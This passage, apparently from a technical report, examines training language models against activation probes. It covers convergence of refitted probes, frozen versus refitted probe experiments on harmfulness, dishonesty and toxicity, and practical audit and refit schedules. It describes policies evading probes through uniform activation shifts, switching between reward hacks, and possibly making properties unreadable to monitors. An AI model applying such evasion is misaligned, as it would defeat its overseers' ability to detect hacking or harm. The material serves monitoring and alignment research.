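If the probe's score influences training, each refit changes what the policy learns, and the policy's new behaviour changes the data for the next refit. This cycle may settle or continue indefinitely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses the general problem of a model whose predictions affect the data it will later see. In one example, a bank uses a classifier to assess loan applicants, who then change their details to get a better score.

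Let v stand for the probe's parameters, w and b together, and let D(v) be the distribution of labelled activations that results from using that probe. Refitting produces

v_new = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(v)

A probe is stable if refitting it on the data it produces returns the same probe. The analysis uses three definitions:

- **Sensitivity, ε.** If two probes differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The difference between datasets is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one must move to match the other.
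- **Joint smoothness, β.** The gradient of the loss with respect to v changes by at most β for each unit of change in v or in a data point.
- **Strong convexity, γ.** As a function of v, the loss curves upwards everywhere at least as much as a parabola with curvature γ, so it has a single, well-defined minimum.

The convergence condition follows from these. Take two probes a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so the gradients of the average loss differ by at most βεd. With curvature of at least γ, a difference of that size moves the minimum by at most βεd/γ. One refit therefore multiplies the distance between the probes by at most εβ/γ. If

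ε < γ/β

this factor is below 1, and repeated refitting converges to a unique stable probe. With a factor of 0.4, for example, five refits reduce the distance from the stable probe to about 1% of its original value. For a probe used only for watching, ε is zero because its scores do not affect the data, and refitting only has to follow changes that would have happened anyway.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that refitting can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions does not hold. In their simplest example, the parameter lies between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 when the parameter is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Each refit sets the parameter to the latest outcome, which reverses the next outcome, so the parameter alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps in the outcome commonly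 arise when people act on a thresholded prediction, as a developer does when filtering flagged rollouts.

A policy with two available hacks could produce the same cycle. If the probe detects only hack A, the policy switches to hack B. After a refit on recent rollouts, the probe detects B but no longer detects A, so the policy switches back. Keeping labelled examples of both hacks can break the cycle, provided one probe can detect both.

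Convexity and smoothness are conditions on the probe's loss, so using a neural policy does not by itself violate them. The conditions on the data are harder to satisfy.

| Condition | Does it hold during reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|
| Strong convexity | Yes for a linear probe with cross-entropy loss and a squared penalty on w and b, but generally not for a neural-network probe |
| Joint smoothness | Yes for that linear probe if its parameters and the activations stay within fixed limits, but not for hinge loss, whose gradient jumps at the margin |
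| Low sensitivity | Unknown, and doubtful when a small change in the probe makes a different hack the most rewarding behaviour |
| The same probe always produces the same data | No, because the policy keeps learning |

The last condition is built into the notation D(v), which depends only on the probe. Under the same probe, a policy will write different rollouts at step 100 and step 500 because it has learned in between. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting some of the change come from outside causes. Convergence then requires a weaker limit on sensitivity, but the stable point moves, sometimes far. This still only partly describes reinforcement learning, where the changes also depend on the probes used earlier in the run.

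The theory is little help in choosing the number of labels either. Its guarantee for finite samples requires a number that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, which is impractically large for activations with 4,096 entries. This is a worst-case bound, so a developer may need fewer.

A stronger squared penalty raises γ and makes convergence easier to guarantee, but it pulls the weights towards zero and can make the probe less accurate. Convergence does not guarantee a good result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which repeated refitting settles on the stable point with the highest possible loss on the data it produces. Refitting against a flawed judge could also settle in a bad state. If the judge misses every remaining hack, the probe and the judge will agree on every rollout, and further refits will change nothing while the policy continues to hack.

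## Fixed and refitted probes compared, and what can still be detected afterwards

The most detailed comparison of fixed and refitted probes so far is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (ETH Zurich and Tübingen, September 2026). The researchers differentiated through the probe instead of using reinforcement learning, and they re-encoded the same labelled text for each refit. The comparison therefore tests re-encoding when the model is trained on gradients through the probe, which PPO and GRPO do not use.

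### How the comparison worked

The researchers wanted to know whether a probe alone could make a harmful model safe, so they began with two models that comply with harmful requests. One was Llama 3 8B Instruct after abliteration, which finds and removes the direction in activation space linked to refusal. The other was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no moderation mechanism. To study dishonesty, they trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, without altering it first.

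The harmfulness probes read layer 19 and were fitted on 750 harmful and 750 benign completions from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The dishonesty probes read layers 20 to 35 and were fitted on examples from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive model answers.

Linear probes used the activation h directly, while non-linear probes first computed ReLU(Eh + e), which multiplies h by a learned matrix E, adds a vector e and sets negative entries to zero. The researchers used either one probe or several at each layer. With several, a token counts as harmful if any probe fires, so the harmless region is a polytope, a shape bounded by one face per probe. Most results are for a single linear probe or a polytope of 16 non-linear probes.

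Each training step in the harmfulness runs went as follows:

1. The model wrote completions of up to 256 tokens for eight harmful and eight benign prompts.
2. The probe scored every token in these completions.
3. An update to a LoRA adapter lowered the loss while the probe stayed unchanged.
4. In the refitted runs, the updated model re-encoded the 1,500 labelled completions, and the researchers fitted the probe to the new activations.

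The loss for K probes is

average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(h)) + β · KL(base ‖ trained)

The first term is zero once every probe gives the token a score of −1 or lower. The second is a KL penalty that keeps the trained model close to the base model on answers to ordinary instructions, with β set to 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty normally covers the same rollouts as the reward, but this one covers only separate harmless text, so it does not directly limit how the model answers a harmful prompt.

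The researchers compared frozen probes with probes refitted after every update, either from a warm start or from scratch. They report frozen-probe runs only for harmfulness, so their honesty results do not show whether refitting was necessary.

### Harmfulness and honesty after training

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, in which a judge scores each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1. On 100 harmful requests from the public JailbreakBench set, the score stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. With refitted probes, it fell much further.

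From each run, the researchers then chose the checkpoint with the lowest JailbreakBench score among those that kept at least 95% of the base model's performance on knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The table shows how these checkpoints scored on 40 different harmful prompts. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, scored 0.09.

| Model and probe | Before training | Frozen | Warm refit | Refit from scratch |
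|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 non-linear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Every refitted probe did far better than its frozen counterpart. The gap persisted when an attacker wrote the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. Under this attack, frozen-probe models scored between 0.41 and 0.64, and warm-refit models scored between 0.01 and 0.14.

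The differences between warm refits and refits from scratch are too small and inconsistent to favour either. A second table in the paper scores the same checkpoints on the same 40 prompts and gives 0.35 instead of 0.22 for Llama with a warm-refit linear probe. If repeated scoring can differ by 0.13, a gap of that size between the two methods is little evidence that one is better.

The researchers measured dishonesty with MASK, a benchmark that elicits a model's beliefs and then applies pressure to contradict them. Before training, Qwen3-14B's answers matched its beliefs in 47% of cases. With warm refits, this rose to 63% for a single linear probe, 70% for the 16 non-linear probes and 75% for a polytope of linear probes. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same 100 prompts both to choose the best checkpoint and to report its score.

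*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a shorter conference version of the study, also found that both kinds of refit greatly reduced harmful answers, while most harmful answers remained with frozen probes.

### Why refitting blocked the easiest evasion

The models evaded the frozen probe by moving all their activations in the same direction. The average scores of harmful and benign completions fell together until the harmful completions' average dropped below the threshold. The two classes remained separable throughout, so the threshold failed rather than the ranking.

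Suppose harmful tokens score 2 on average and benign tokens −2. A typical harmful token adds 3 to the loss, and a benign one adds nothing. If an update lowers every score by 3, the averages become −1 and −5, and the loss falls to about zero. The gradient disappears too, so training stops changing the model even though it still writes harmful text.

A refit reverses this. The labelled texts have shifted by the same amount, so the new fit raises b by 3. The scores return to 2 and −2, and the harmful tokens again add 3 to the loss. A uniform shift therefore helps the model for only one step. A lasting reduction requires one of three other changes:

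- The model writes text that resembles the benign examples.
- It encodes its own harmful text differently from the harmful text in the labelled set, so the refits never learn to detect it.
- It encodes harmful and benign text so similarly that no probe of this kind can separate them.

The fall in StrongREJECT scores shows that the models' text changed. Re-encoding cannot correct a mismatch between the model's own text and the labelled set. If the model stopped separating harmful from benign text at all, later audits would also be less reliable.

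During training, the refitted linear probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees from their starting direction. The researchers interpret this as the probe following a moving representation of harmfulness, but two probes can be far apart even when the model has not changed. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, fitted ten probes to the same unchanged model using different samples of 500 texts. The average cosine between them was 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen study used the same texts for every refit, so differences between samples cannot explain its rotation. But many directions can separate the same two classes, and even a small change in the activations may change which one fits best.

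### What the models wrote instead

The refitted probes made harmful answers rare, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers to harmful prompts at the chosen warm-refit checkpoints. Some answers reinterpreted the request, as when Llama responded to a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb" dish. Others appeared to comply but were useless, such as a script for secretly mining cryptocurrency that called nonexistent functions. A large share, especially from Mistral, was disrupted text, with phrases repeated endlessly or strings of stray characters.

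All of these answers receive a low harmfulness score, so the score cannot distinguish a model that declines from one that breaks down. The KL term may explain the broken text, since it did nothing to keep answers to harmful prompts fluent. Applying a KL penalty to the rollouts themselves, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, would penalize such text. The damage did not spread to harmless requests in general, and the models refused at most 6% of a set of safe prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. In the honesty runs, Qwen3-14B remained coherent and often challenged the false premise it was asked to support.

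The improvement in safety was also fragile. When the researchers further trained the Llama model from the 16-probe warm-refit run on 400 benign conversations, its harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct barely changed under the same training, ending at 0.12. One explanation, which they did not test, is that the adapter made only a small change to a model whose refusals had already been removed. This result gives developers who use a refitted probe in one stage of training a reason to measure the behaviour again after every later stage.

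### The dispute over later auditing

Refitting worked better in this comparison, but it might also leave the model harder to inspect afterwards. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, raised this concern in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026). He broadly supports research on using internals in training, but is more worried about methods that regularly retrain the probe. He argues that a developer can probably fit a new, working probe after training against a frozen one, but that training against a probe that keeps adapting might produce a model that no probe can easily read.

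Nanda also expects refitting to make the method more effective. Both predictions follow from his view that gradient descent tends to find the easiest way to lower the loss. If good behaviour would satisfy the probe, the model should learn it as long as evading the probe is harder. Refitting removes the easy ways to evade the probe, which makes good behaviour more likely. But if good behaviour is still harder to learn than evasion, the remaining way to lower the loss is to make the property unreadable.

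A commenter questioned the second part of this argument. Training against a probe can improve the model, shift its representations in a way that a new probe can still read, or shift them so that a new probe of the same kind no longer works. Nanda accepts the risk of the last outcome when the probe is frozen. The commenter asked why that risk should be much higher once a readable shift has occurred. A model that has shifted its representations once may well do so again, but the next shift could be just as readable as the first.

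Nanda replied that each refit followed by more training puts pressure on the model to make the property unreadable to probes, and that this pressure will eventually succeed. If each refit had an independent 1% chance of leaving the property unreadable, the chance of this happening at least once in 100 refits would be 63%. Neither side estimated the real chance, which could be close to zero if the model needs to represent the property to do its task. For example, a model that answers harmful and harmless requests differently must still distinguish them somewhere.

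The same commenter suggested carrying the gradient through the fitting of the probe as well as through its score. The update would then account for how the refitted probe would respond to a change in the activations. In the example above, a uniform shift would offer no benefit even for a single step, because the recalculated b would cancel it. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen researchers instead kept the probe fixed during each update. Carrying the gradient through the fitting would remove the incentive for simple shifts, but it would also let the gradient push directly towards making the classes inseparable.

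### The case for an untouched test

Critics of training on a model's internals object to it whether the probe is fixed or refitted. They call it "the most forbidden technique", a phrase the writer Zvi Mowshowitz used in 2025, and want to reserve interpretability for testing, much as researchers keep test data out of training. If developers train only on a model's behaviour, they can still look for problems in its written reasoning and then in its activations. If they train on the activations and the warning signs disappear, the model may have improved or may have learned to hide the problem, and developers have fewer independent ways to tell which.

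One participant in the discussion of Nanda's essay added that AI companies would probably adopt a useful method unless someone had shown that it causes such hiding. He thought this was the wrong burden of proof. A company might appear to solve reward hacking with an internal detector and have no other detector it trusts.

Nanda replies that "internals" covers many different tools. Non-linear probes may still work after linear ones fail, and losing a probe for one concept need not affect probes for others. He also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as a test, and says he does not trust any existing lie detector. Both points weaken the case for a complete ban, but some check that training has not influenced is still needed. Having different weights does not guarantee that a second probe is independent.

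### How repeated refits could erase a signal

A method from fairness research shows how Nanda's worry could come true. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes iterative nullspace projection, a method for removing information such as gender from word vectors. It fits a linear classifier for the property, removes the direction the classifier used, fits another classifier to what is left, and repeats.

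For a classifier with weights w, each round replaces a vector x with

Px = x − (w·x / w·w) w

If w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), then w·x = 10 and w·w = 25, so Px = x − (10/25)w = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of w and Px is zero, as it is for every projected vector, so the classifier gives them all the same score and can't tell them apart.

One round is rarely enough, because several directions may carry the same information. The next round uses a new classifier to find another of these directions, at a right angle to the first, and removes it too. Before Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on a set of word vectors, a linear classifier could separate the vectors by gender with 100% accuracy. Afterwards, accuracy was 49.3%, no better than guessing between two classes.

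The refitted probes rotated by up to 90 degrees, which would also fit this pattern. Training might have removed the information along one direction, so that the next probe had to rely on another. The representation could also have simply moved. Telling these explanations apart requires the accuracy of new probes as well as the angle, because repeated removal should eventually make new probes less accurate.

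The ETH Zurich and Tübingen runs were short by this standard. With 50 refits, training could have removed at most 50 independent directions through a single linear probe, about 1.2% of the 4,096 dimensions in Mistral's activations. However, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection, based on the average vector of each class, blocked linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of the iterative method. What can still be detected therefore depends on which directions training removes, and the number of refits is a poor guide to that.

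Iterative projection is also a worst case because it deletes a direction from stored vectors by design. The probe loss only requires activations to move past a margin, which a uniform shift can achieve without removing any information, and the KL term penalises changes that damage ordinary text.

Information may remain even when linear probes can no longer detect it. After the 35 rounds, a small neural network could still identify gender with 85.0% accuracy. This supports Nanda's point that non-linear probes may work when linear ones fail. But training against non-linear probes could make them fail too. *Shielded Representations* (2023) extends the iterative method to neural-network classifiers, using their gradients to decide how to change each vector.

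### What new probes could still read

The ETH Zurich and Tübingen researchers tested the worry by fitting new linear probes to the trained models. The table gives each new probe's AUROC at the best layer, measured on 250 harmful and 250 benign held-out completions.

| Model and probe used in training | Before training | Frozen | Warm refit | Refit from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
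| Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Llama, 16 non-linear probes | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Refitting had almost no effect on these scores. In each row, frozen and refitted probes are within 0.01 of each other. Training against 16 non-linear probes lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04, whether the probes were frozen or refitted. The probes' design may therefore matter more for later auditing than how often the developer refits them. With a sample of this size, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.03, so even this drop is uncertain.

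Nanda was right that refitting would make the method more effective and that a new probe would work after training against a frozen one. His main worry did not come true in these runs. Parekh and Goyal also found that a newly fitted probe worked after training with ProFIL, although their training probe was fixed and read a frozen copy of the model.

When the researchers fitted a new probe from scratch at every layer and step, harmfulness stayed readable almost everywhere but became harder to read at some later layers. Reporting only the best layer's score hides this decline, so a developer whose audit depends on a particular layer should test that layer.

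The results were broadly similar on other data. On an independent set of harmful and harmless prompts, AUROC changed by at most 0.02. On completions to the fine-tuning prompts, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.91 for Mistral trained against 16 non-linear probes. New dishonesty probes reached 0.98 to 0.99 on examples like those used for fitting, compared with 0.99 before training. On MASK they reached only 0.69 to 0.72, but a probe on the untrained model reached only 0.73, so detection of dishonesty under pressure was already poor before training.

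All these tests measured whether the trained model distinguishes harmful from harmless text that it reads. The main tests used dataset text, and the completions to the fine-tuning prompts came from the base model. An auditor would also want to detect harm in what the trained model writes, which the model could encode differently from harmful text written by others.

High scores from a new probe can be hard to interpret. The researchers ran one over a trained model's harmless recipe for a "bomb" dessert. The average score was low, but the highest token scores fell on the word "bomb". The researchers conclude that the harmful concept remains detectable. But the probe may have been responding to the word, in which case the high scores are a false alarm and not evidence about whether the model is hiding harm.

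The study's small scale limits its relevance to longer training. The runs lasted 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for dishonesty, trained only small adapters, and used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Nanda's example was refitting the probe every 100 steps. Fifty refits at that rate would cover 5,000 steps and leave far more time for the model's representations to change between refits.

### Toxicity and the shortage of positive examples

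Wehner and Fritz studied the same question with Gemma-3-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. They fitted linear probes to detect toxic responses and kept them frozen during two kinds of training. Afterwards they tested three sets of probes: the ones used in training, held-out probes fitted beforehand but never used in training, and new probes fitted to the trained model.

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a model learns from pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable. For each prompt, the starting model wrote five responses, and either a probe or a text classifier picked the least and most toxic to form the pair. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while a penalty, backpropagated through the probe, discouraged activations that the probe scored as toxic. Before training, about 22% to 23% of the model's responses were toxic.

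| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

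Results from the supervised runs agree with the larger study. A penalty from one probe lowered that probe's AUROC from 0.974 to 0.942, but a new probe reached 0.973. Held-out probes lost less AUROC than the training probe did, which gives some support for keeping a probe out of training as a check.

Wehner and Fritz were surprised that DPO with probes preserved detection better than DPO with a text classifier. They suggest that the model has to keep the features that distinguish preferred from rejected responses. The training probes may also have held up for a simpler reason. They scored only the starting model's responses, before DPO began, so later changes to the activations could not improve the score. The same is true when a probe reads a frozen copy of the model.

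The paper also concludes that fitting new probes after training recovers high accuracy, but its DPO results don't support this. In all three DPO runs, the new probes did worse than the held-out ones, and after training with the text classifier they reached only 0.770. The new probes may have had too few toxic examples. The original probes used 500 responses each, and about 115 of those would have been toxic at the starting rate. At a rate of 11%, 500 new responses would contain only 55. Re-encoding old labelled text avoids this shortage, which may be one reason the refits in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* worked so consistently.

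Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and describe their results as noisy. Toxicity is also easy to detect from text alone, so their experiment doesn't show how well probes would work on a property that is hard to detect from the output.

### Comparisons made during reinforcement learning

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares frozen and refitted probes during GRPO with a reward for coding. The frozen probe's score fell at every checkpoint, from 0.864 to 0.714. The score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792, so refitting prevented about half of the loss.

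The paper concludes that a fixed probe becomes less compatible with later versions of the model, but that the comparison cannot distinguish a rotated representation from lost information. Even the refitted probe lost 0.072 when the reward came from coding. If a refitted probe deteriorates during a run with a probe penalty, the penalty may not be the cause, and a developer would need a second run without it to find out. The paper studies how well probes decode state described in a prompt, and such state may behave differently from deception or harmfulness.

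This comparison measures what a probe can detect, not what the policy learns to do. Refitting made little difference to detection in *The Obfuscation Atlas* but a large one in the ETH Zurich and Tübingen study. The two kinds of gradient would explain this contrast, because refitting corrects for activation shifts caused by gradients through the probe, but re-encoding old examples does little to account for new text.

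A direct test would train several policies with a probe penalty, freeze the probe in some runs, and refit it on newly labelled rollouts in the others. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) provides suitable controls. It compares policies trained against probes with one trained without the loophole, one trained with the loophole but no monitor, and others whose monitors use the true labels with a set share flipped. The flipped labels would be especially useful because they could show how accurate a labeller must be for refitting to do more good than harm.

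## When to refit and what it costs

A failed probe keeps shaping the reward until the developer refits it, but refitting too often uses labels and compute and changes the reward for little benefit. To decide when to refit, the developer needs checks that show whether the probe is out of date and what kind of repair it needs.

### What a falling flag rate can mean

The share of rollouts that a probe flags is easy to log, but it can fall for opposite reasons. Suppose 10% of rollouts contain a hack, and the probe starts with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. Any of three changes could reduce the flags per 10,000 rollouts from 1,080 to 288.

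| Situation | Rollouts with a hack | Hacks flagged | False alarms | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 1,080 |
| The policy hacks less | 100 | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| The policy hacks as often but evades the probe | 1,000 | 108 | 180 | 288 |
| The policy hacks as often and all scores drift down | 1,000 | 288 | 0 | 288 |

The last row assumes normally distributed scores that all fall by about 1.8 standard deviations.

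Checking flagged rollouts does little to distinguish improvement from evasion, because 31% of the flags are correct after a real improvement and 38% after evasion. Checking unflagged rollouts is much more informative, because a random sample of 100 would contain about nine hacks after evasion and most likely none after a real improvement.

A policy's representations can also drift while it behaves well. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes a run with a probe penalty in which the policy never hacked, so every flag was a false alarm. By step 400 the flags had almost disappeared, but the representations had drifted about half as far as in runs where drift accompanied hacking. The drift made the probe look more accurate because it removed false alarms and there were no hacks to miss. The paper therefore advises developers to monitor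 drift even when the outputs look good.

A rising reward is not a reliable guide either. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a case in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When this happens, the book recommends first checking the reward's separate components and a sample of the model's behaviour.

### Five checks and what they call for

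| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show | Response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score a fixed labelled set, re-encoded by the current policy | Whether the probe still ranks and flags known examples correctly | Errors on behaviour that the set lacks | Reset the threshold if the ranking holds; otherwise refit on the re-encoded set |
| Compare scores from the policy and the frozen copy on the same new rollouts | How far the weight shift has moved the scores, without any labels | Whether the probe's verdicts are right | Run the fixed-set check at once |
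| Label an audit sample of new rollouts | Recall, false alarms and the frequency of the behaviour now | Anything the labeller also misses, or a small fall in recall | Label more rollouts of the kind the probe misses, then refit |
| Fit a new probe and compare it with the one in use | Whether the activations still contain the information | Whether the policy hides behaviour that the labels do not cover | Replace the old probe if the new one is better; if both are poor, try more labels or another layer |
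| Score rollouts with a held-out probe | Whether only the training probe's score has improved | Evasion that fools both probes | Audit the rollouts on which the two probes disagree |

The first check should log recall at the false-positive rate the probe will run at, as well as AUROC. Duan also measured recall at a 1% false-positive rate before and after each model update. For probes that detect high-stakes requests, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but the median fall in recall was 11.7 percentage points. Resetting the threshold would not recover that recall, because the measure already assumes a threshold suited to the updated model. The exact size of the fall is uncertain, since each test set had at most 150 negative examples and 1% of those is one or two.

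For the second check, the number of verdicts that change between the frozen copy and the policy matters more than the average gap in their probe scores. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tracks the share of samples whose verdicts change from positive to negative because of drift. A gap of one point is harmless if no rollout scores within one point of the threshold. If the developer trains with LoRA, this check needs no second model in memory, because switching off the adapter restores the starting model.

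The fourth check should compare the new probe with the old one on labelled examples held out from both. If the old probe has an AUROC of 0.75, a new probe at 0.97 shows that the information is still in the activations but the old weights no longer fit it. A new probe at 0.76 is harder to interpret, because the policy may have stopped representing the property, or the labels may be too few or wrong.

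A held-out probe works best if it differs from the training probe in its layer, its fitting data or both. Wehner and Fritz concluded that using several different probes has little practical benefit when a developer can fit new ones after training. A held-out probe can still give a warning during the run without new labels, but it can easily lose its independence. For example, a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best held-out score has begun to select for that score too.

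### How many labelled rollouts an audit needs

An audit estimates recall from the positives in the sample, so the number of positives determines its precision. If the developer finds n positives and the probe catches a share p of them, the 95% Wilson interval for recall is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. If the probe catches 90 of 100 positives, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. With 9 of 10, it runs from 60% to 98%, and with 360 of 400, from 87% to 93%.

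The interval also works when the observed rate is zero, where simpler formulas give a zero-width interval. Parekh and Goyal use it for rates of this kind. When their probe flagged none of 500 mathematics solutions, the upper limit was 0.8%.

Detecting a change takes more labels than estimating recall once, because both audits contain error. For recall that falls from p₁ to p₂, the number of positives needed in each audit is roughly

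n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level. The last column shows how many random rollouts someone would have to label to find that many positives if 2% of rollouts contain the behaviour.

| Fall in recall | Positives needed per audit | Random rollouts to label at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 680 | 34,000 |
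| 90% to 80% | 200 | 10,000 |
| 90% to 70% | 60 | 3,000 |
| 90% to 60% | 30 | 1,500 |

For rare behaviour, then, a random audit can find a collapse but not a gradual decline. Small evaluations can also rank models incorrectly. Verma describes a comparison in which the models' ranking on 36 samples changed when the sample grew to 500.

Choosing high-scoring rollouts to label finds more positives for fitting the probe, but it distorts the recall estimate unless the developer applies the sampling weights. In the earlier example, the top tenth of rollouts by score held 140 of 200 positives. If the threshold sits at the edge of that tenth, true recall is 70%. But labeling 100 rollouts from the top group and 100 from the rest would yield, on average, about 14 flagged positives and fewer than one unflagged positive. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 95%. Even with them, the estimate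 depends heavily on whether the sample includes one missed hack.

The fixed labelled set can detect smaller changes because the probe scores the same texts each time. Suppose the probe catches 90 of 100 positives at one checkpoint and 83 at the next, having newly missed eight and newly caught one. If new misses and new catches were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. With a separate sample of 100 positives at each checkpoint, a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time even if recall had not changed. The greater precision applies only to the kinds of behaviour in the set.

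False alarms are easier to measure because benign rollouts are plentiful. If the probe flags 10 of 500 benign rollouts, the confidence interval for the false-positive rate is 1.1% to 3.6%. Huang and colleagues set the threshold with a rule that accounts for sample size. Given n benign scores and a target false-positive rate α, they rank the scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 1% target therefore needs at least 99 benign rollouts.

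### How often to check and refit

Refitting at every step keeps the probe closest to the current policy. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* does this, and Huang and colleagues do the same with their robot. Refitting this often takes the most compute, and it adds random variation to the reward because each refit gives slightly different weights even if the policy has barely changed. A refit that runs in the background leaves the probe at least one policy update behind.

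Refitting at fixed intervals takes fewer resources and is easier to plan, but a failed probe can stay in use for a whole interval. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's puzzle runs, the probe's score began to diverge from the true score after about 30 steps, and most of the damage had occurred by step 60, so a refit at step 100 would have come too late. Drift can also be uneven. Du and colleagues found that most of the growth in amplified features came in the first 50 steps. These two results favour short intervals at the start, which the developer can lengthen if the checks show no problems.

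The third option is to refit only when a check fails. This saves labels, but the developer has to choose how bad a result must be to trigger a refit, and frequent checks produce false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of failing by accident, and the checks are independent, 20 of them have a 64% chance of producing at least one unnecessary refit. Requiring two failures in a row makes unnecessary refits less likely but delays the response to a real problem.

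Checking a probe takes less work than repairing it, so the two do not need the same schedule. A developer can run the checks that need no new labels every 10 or 20 steps, refit when a check fails, and set a maximum number of steps between audits, since only an audit can reveal new behaviour. Duan recommends a similar division for fine-tuning, where every update triggers a check but not necessarily a repair. For cases with too many probes to check at once, Duan trained a model to predict which ones will deteriorate, using only information from before the update. The model beat simple averages in three of four tests.

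Duan also orders the repairs by effort. The easiest, realignment, adjusts the updated model's activations to suit the old probe and needs no labels. The next are recalibrating the scores, fitting on a few labels, and full retraining. In a test grid of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and realignment was enough for all of them. This is encouraging for weight shift, but the test texts stayed the same, no model had trained against the probe, and realignment cannot teach a probe to recognize a new kind of hack.

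Another way to refit less often is to choose a probe that drifts less. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests anchored probes, which classify an activation by how similar it is to the activations of a set of reference texts. After fine-tuning on refusals, ordinary probes on a 3-billion-parameter model lost about 8 to 10 points of AUROC on a scale of 100. Probes with one global set of anchors lost fewer than 5 on average. A version with local anchors also helped on this model but did worse than ordinary probes on one with 7 billion parameters, so the design needs testing on the model it will monitor.

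### What a new probe does to the reward

The same rollout can receive a different score after a refit, so the developer cannot directly compare scores from before and after the refit. Under GRPO, adding the same amount to every score does not affect training, provided one version of the probe scored the whole group, but a change in the spread of scores gives the probe more or less weight relative to the task reward.

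To keep one readable curve for the whole run, the developer can score the last batch before the switch with both probes. If the old probe averages 0.42 on that batch and the new one 0.55, then 0.13 of any jump in the log comes from the refit. This takes almost no extra compute if both probes are at the same layer, since they can use the same activations.

Each logged score needs a record of what produced it:

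- the probe's weights, layer and pooling rule
- the threshold, and any scaling of the activations
- the penalty weight λ
- the policy checkpoint whose activations the probe read
- the labelled examples used in the fit

The checkpoint matters most in systems that generate rollouts and update the policy at the same time, where one batch may contain text from several versions of the policy. The developer should take each group's activations from a single checkpoint.

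The record should include thresholds because changing them can change the reward even when the probe isn't refitted. Parekh and Goyal simulated, but did not train with, a rule that ties the filter's threshold to the policy's recent success rate. The rule set the threshold at 0.21 when 11% of answers were correct and at 0.28 when 18% were. Such a rule changes how much redundant reasoning the filter tolerates, whereas resetting a drifted threshold is meant to keep that tolerance the same.

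The developer must also be able to undo a bad refit. If the policy has already trained on the new probe's scores, restoring the old probe does not remove what the policy learned from those scores. The developer should therefore save the policy and the optimiser's state just before each switch, and return to that point if the next audit is worse. Running the new probe on rollouts for a few steps before using its scores in training catches the most obvious failures with less compute.

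### What each arrangement costs in compute

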